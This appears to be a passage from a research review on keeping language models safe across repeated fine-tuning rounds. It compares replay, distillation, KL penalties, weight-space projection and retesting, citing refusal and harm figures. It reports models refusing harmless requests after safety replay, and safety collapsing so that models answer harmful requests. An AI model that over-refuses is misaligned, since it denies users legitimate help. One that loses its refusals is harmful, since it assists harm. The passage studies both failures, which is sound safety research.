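Replay almost eliminated harmful answers but made both Llama and Mistral refuse many more harmless requests. Distillation kept each model's behavior close to what it was before, so it worked well for Llama, which was already fairly safe, but left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. None of the methods noticeably hurt performance on the new tasks, so a developer who checked only task scores would miss the extra refusals. For two task orders on Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

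Replay preserved safety much less well in Guo and colleagues' sequence. With 10% safety data in each round, the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 50.9 over five rounds. It fell to 24.9 without that data. The score also measures truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusal may do little to protect.

The choice of safety examples also matters. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added safety examples to 20,000 harmless ones in a single round of SFT on Llama 2 7B. On a scale from 0 to 4, the harm score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly over the categories of harm. With 1,000 examples, random and even selection gave similar scores, 0.57 and 0.53. Too many safety examples again led to unnecessary refusals.

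A replay set can also come from the model itself. Sabbaghi and colleagues had their safety-trained models write new answers to 5% of the safety prompts and added these to the GSM8K data. With this replay, FRPO preserved more safety than GRPO. All of these replay studies used SFT for the later round. In an RL round, the developer would have to add harmful prompts and a reward for refusing them, and this remains untested over a long sequence of rounds.

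A KL penalty's effect over many rounds depends on which model is the reference. Suppose each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, and the penalty lets the model lose 5% of its remaining refusals per round. A model that starts by refusing 98% of harmful requests will then refuse about 59% after ten rounds. If the original model remains the reference, the penalty grows with the total change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the original model, while Guo and colleagues used the previous round's model.

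Guo and colleagues' penalty played a minor part in their full method. Most of the protection came from projection, which finds the directions in weight space that matter most for safe answers and removes them from each task update:

g′ = g − V Vᵀ g

Here g is the update and the columns of V are the safety directions. In the first-order approximation for shared weights, projection brings the inner product between the task update and the refusal gradient close to zero. After three rounds, projection raised the safety score from 43.6 to 82.4. The KL penalty added 1.3 points, and retesting with repair added another 1.5. With all three, the score still fell about 2 points per round, to 81.6 after five rounds. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to the reverse problem, preserving a model's other abilities while it learns to be safe.

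For the retest, Guo and colleagues gave the model 200 harmful requests after each round. If its refusal rate had fallen more than 5% below the original model's, they trained it briefly on safety examples. They needed this repair after only 3 of 15 rounds, because projection had prevented most of the damage. Comparing with the original model also matters here because a test with 200 requests has a standard error of about 2 points at a refusal rate of 90%, so a comparison with the previous round could miss a small loss every time.

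Safety training after a long run of self-training may recover very little of the lost safety. Shao and colleagues safety-trained a model after Absolute Zero, and its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%. If they used the 400 HarmBench requests, as these percentages suggest, the model gave 13 more safe answers, which could be chance. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes including safety training in every round instead. The agent collects its own failures and writes corrections, which a verifier scores for safety, usefulness and unnecessary refusals. The agent then trains on the corrections with SFT, followed by policy optimisation.

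Checking the model's internals takes less work than retesting its refusals, but it cannot replace the retest. In Mistral, unprotected training and replay rotated the refusal direction by almost the same amount, yet the unprotected model gave harmful answers 69.6% of the time and the replay model 1.0%. The timing of tests also matters, especially for agents that learn continuously. In the refund experiment, a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but the agent's safety had collapsed by round 60.
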